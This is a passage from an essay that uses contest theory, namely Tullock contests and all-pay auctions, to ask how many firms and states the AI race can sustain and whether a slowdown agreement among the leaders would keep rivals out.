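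This is a weak test, because the formula can turn any set of shares into valuations. A stricter test is to work out how decisive the contest, as measured by r, could be. In a Tullock contest with fixed efforts, an active player must win at least 1 − 1/r of the time to avoid losing money. If r were 1.25, xAI would need to win 20 percent of the time, but its computing power would give it only about an 8 percent chance. It avoids a loss only if r is at most about 1.1. So if all five are competing for a single prize and none expects to lose money, the outcome follows effort only slightly more closely than in a lottery.

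Investors' behaviour also counts against the idea that the AI race has a single prize. In a single-prize all-pay auction, the second player gains nothing on average, and the first gains little if the two are closely matched. Anthropic sold shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, while OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Dina 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). Most of the bidding is still to come. OpenAI's planned computing bill rose from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July (Stan 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

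Investors therefore expect both companies to make large profits even after paying for all this. That makes sense if there are several prizes. If three players value a prize at 10, 8 and 5, the second player gains 3 on average when there are two prizes, but nothing when there is only one. The investors may be wrong, and OpenAI was having trouble finding the $20 billion.

The field could still narrow. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected Anthropic and OpenAI to take a growing share of the world's computing power. If the two began with a combined 20 percent and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. Their budgets have also come closer together. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on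 Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). Anthropic's third-quarter spending works out at nearly $40 billion a year. Two contestants who value the prize equally should spend about the same, whether the contest is an all-pay auction or a lottery.

By December, however, OpenAI's revenue had not grown for two months, Google was gaining customers and Amazon had released its first open model, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). None of that suggests that the companies outside the top two are about to stop spending.

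### A contestant that rents out its machines

xAI looks like the clearest case of a weaker contestant that keeps bidding. Its owner, Elon Musk, conceded in November 2026 that its next model, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to the International Business Times. SpaceX still planned to invest up to $88 billion that year (though it builds rockets and satellites too).

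Part of that money paid for data centres that xAI's rivals now use. SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. By October the agreements with Anthropic were worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX.

The basic model leaves out one reason for a third player to compete, which is that it may be able to recover most of a losing bid. xAI can build a data centre, try to catch up, and rent the machines to the leader if it fails. Musk may also expect xAI to move up from third place soon. He predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, and a player that expects to overtake the leaders has reason to bid even in an all-pay auction.

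Other developers did give up. Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI in March 2024, and Inflection turned to adapting AI for business customers. When Adept's founders left for Amazon that June, Adept said that to keep building its own general models, it would have had to focus much of its attention on raising money. Character.AI said in August 2024 that it would make more use of other companies' models. All three were start-ups without another large business to support them.

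These exits fit the two-bidder result, but they fit a lottery contest equally well, because rivals below a certain strength also stay out of a lottery contest. The exits are evidence only against a contest with r below 1, in which every rival takes part.

### Competing on a small budget

Some Chinese developers spend far less than the American leaders and remain in the race. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* gives these figures:

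| Developer | Total costs | Computing for research | Computing for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $9.7 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.32 billion | $0.14 billion | $0.04 billion |
| Z.ai | $0.31 billion | $0.18 billion | $0.01 billion |

Anthropic spent more than twenty times as much on research computing as Z.ai did. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in an October 2026 comparison of hacking abilities, about six or seven months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. In general ability, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in the first half of the year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

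Epoch AI's explanation is that a company at the frontier must run expensive experiments to find out which of its many research ideas work on a large scale, while a company behind it can see what worked and skip many of the failures. If this advantage ends once the follower reaches the frontier, the companies' cost curves cross, as in Siegel's example where a third firm is active.

Followers that spend less may also be competing for a different prize. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and some earn money indirectly, by using AI to attract customers to their cloud services or advertising. A company that gives away its models to sell something else can do well without coming first.

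China's largest technology companies have much bigger budgets. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, then about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That averages less than $20 billion a year, while Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026.

### Whether only two states compete

The case for a two-state race rests on where developers train the largest models. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training computation in a database of notable models. He cautions that the database doesn't cover all national investment or capability.

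If only two of nearly two hundred states, the United States and China, are competing, that would fit the theorem. But their spending doesn't look like that of two equally motivated players. In an all-pay auction or a lottery, two countries that valued winning at the same amount of money should spend about the same, even if their costs differed. The American companies plan to spend many times more than anything Alibaba has announced.

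One reason for the gap between the two countries' spending may be that American export controls keep Chinese developers from buying the best chips freely. The controls could explain the gap by limiting how many chips China can buy, but not by raising the price of chips there, because in both kinds of contest a higher price would lower the two countries' spending equally. Another reason is that most American spending comes from companies trying to beat one another, not from a single bidder, and these companies would probably spend a great deal even if China dropped out.

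Other governments are paying for AI. The European Commission plans seven large computing centres for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported in November 2026. In January 2025 the British government promised to expand its public computing capacity for AI research twentyfold by 2030. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 agreed to build a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI and Oracle would operate.

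These programmes are too small to be serious bids for first place. The whole European plan would cost less than OpenAI expects to spend on computing in one year. In a lottery contest between states, Europe might still be a weak third contestant that spends a little for a small chance of winning.

They seem more likely to be aiming for something else. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, described Europe's wider goal as technological sovereignty and thought it would take at least €500 billion. Europe can become less dependent on foreign suppliers whoever builds the most capable AI, and other countries can do the same without taking anything from Europe. The British programme provides a service to researchers. The Abu Dhabi project gives the Emirates a share in the business of running AI, and it may add to the American effort, since an American developer will use the machines.

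European companies may have larger ambitions than their governments. Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed a data-centre agreement worth billions of dollars in July 2026, according to the Chinese news brief *OpenAI将云支出预期上调至7500亿美元* (金融界, 2026). But this deal, too, involves an American company, and Microsoft is a rival developer.

The two-state claim is plausible if the prize is being first with the most capable AI. But it is little help in predicting how many states will spend money on AI, because most of them can get what they want without coming first.

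### If only the two leaders slow down

In an all-pay auction, if the two strongest of three players openly agreed to stop, the third could win with a tiny bid.

An agreement to slow down is more likely than an agreement to stop. Suppose the valuations are again 10, 8 and 5, and players 1 and 2 promise publicly to bid no more than 3. Player 3 can now win for certain by bidding a cent more than 3, for a gain of almost 2. In equilibrium it makes that bid 70 percent of the time and otherwise spreads its bids between 0 and 3. Player 1 bids nothing in 40 percent of auctions, and player 2 drops out.

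| | No agreement | Leaders limited to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's average bid | 4 | 0.9 |
| Player 2's average bid | 3.2 | 0 |
| Player 3's average bid | 0 | 2.55 |
| Average total | 7.2 | 3.45 |
| Player 3's chance of winning | 0% | 91% |

The agreement cuts total effort by more than half, but player 3 then wins nine times out of ten. A limit that binds everybody helps player 3 much less. Under the common limit of 1.6 in the earlier example, player 3 won only a third of the time.

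The leaders could keep player 3 out by choosing a limit of 5 or more, because to outbid them, player 3 would have to pay more than the prize is worth to it. But a limit that high doesn't slow the leaders down. If the limit is 5, player 1 bids exactly 5 in three auctions out of four and less than 2 in the rest, so its average bid is still 4, and player 2's average stays at 3.2. To reduce their combined average spending, the leaders would need a limit below 3.6, and both would then bid the limit every time.

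The two leaders can therefore both lower their bids and still keep player 3 out only if player 3's valuation is below 3.6, which is 45 percent of player 2's. If player 3's valuation were 3, the leaders could each bid 3. Their combined bids would fall from 7.2 to 6, and player 3 would gain nothing by bidding.

In a lottery contest, the third player gains less from the same kind of agreement. With valuations of 10, 8 and 5, suppose both leaders cut their efforts in half. Player 3's best response is to increase its effort from 0.28 to 1.11, which raises its chance of winning from 6 to 33 percent. This increase offsets a little over a third of the leaders' cut, so the race as a whole still slows.

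An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI alone would probably fail to keep Google out. Google's models were close behind theirs in late 2026 and briefly ahead of OpenAI's, so it is hard to believe that its valuation is less than half the second company's. Meta and xAI might also speed up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's prospectus as showing that the company would accept evaluators inside its offices even if no one else did, but would slow its development only if the rest of the industry did too. Under the model, one would expect this from a leader with a strong third rival.

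An agreement between the United States and China has a better chance of working. If every other state is far behind, the two governments could set a limit that would slow their own developers but still be too high for anyone else to reach profitably. They would have to enforce it on all companies in both countries, including those that could move their work to a data centre abroad.
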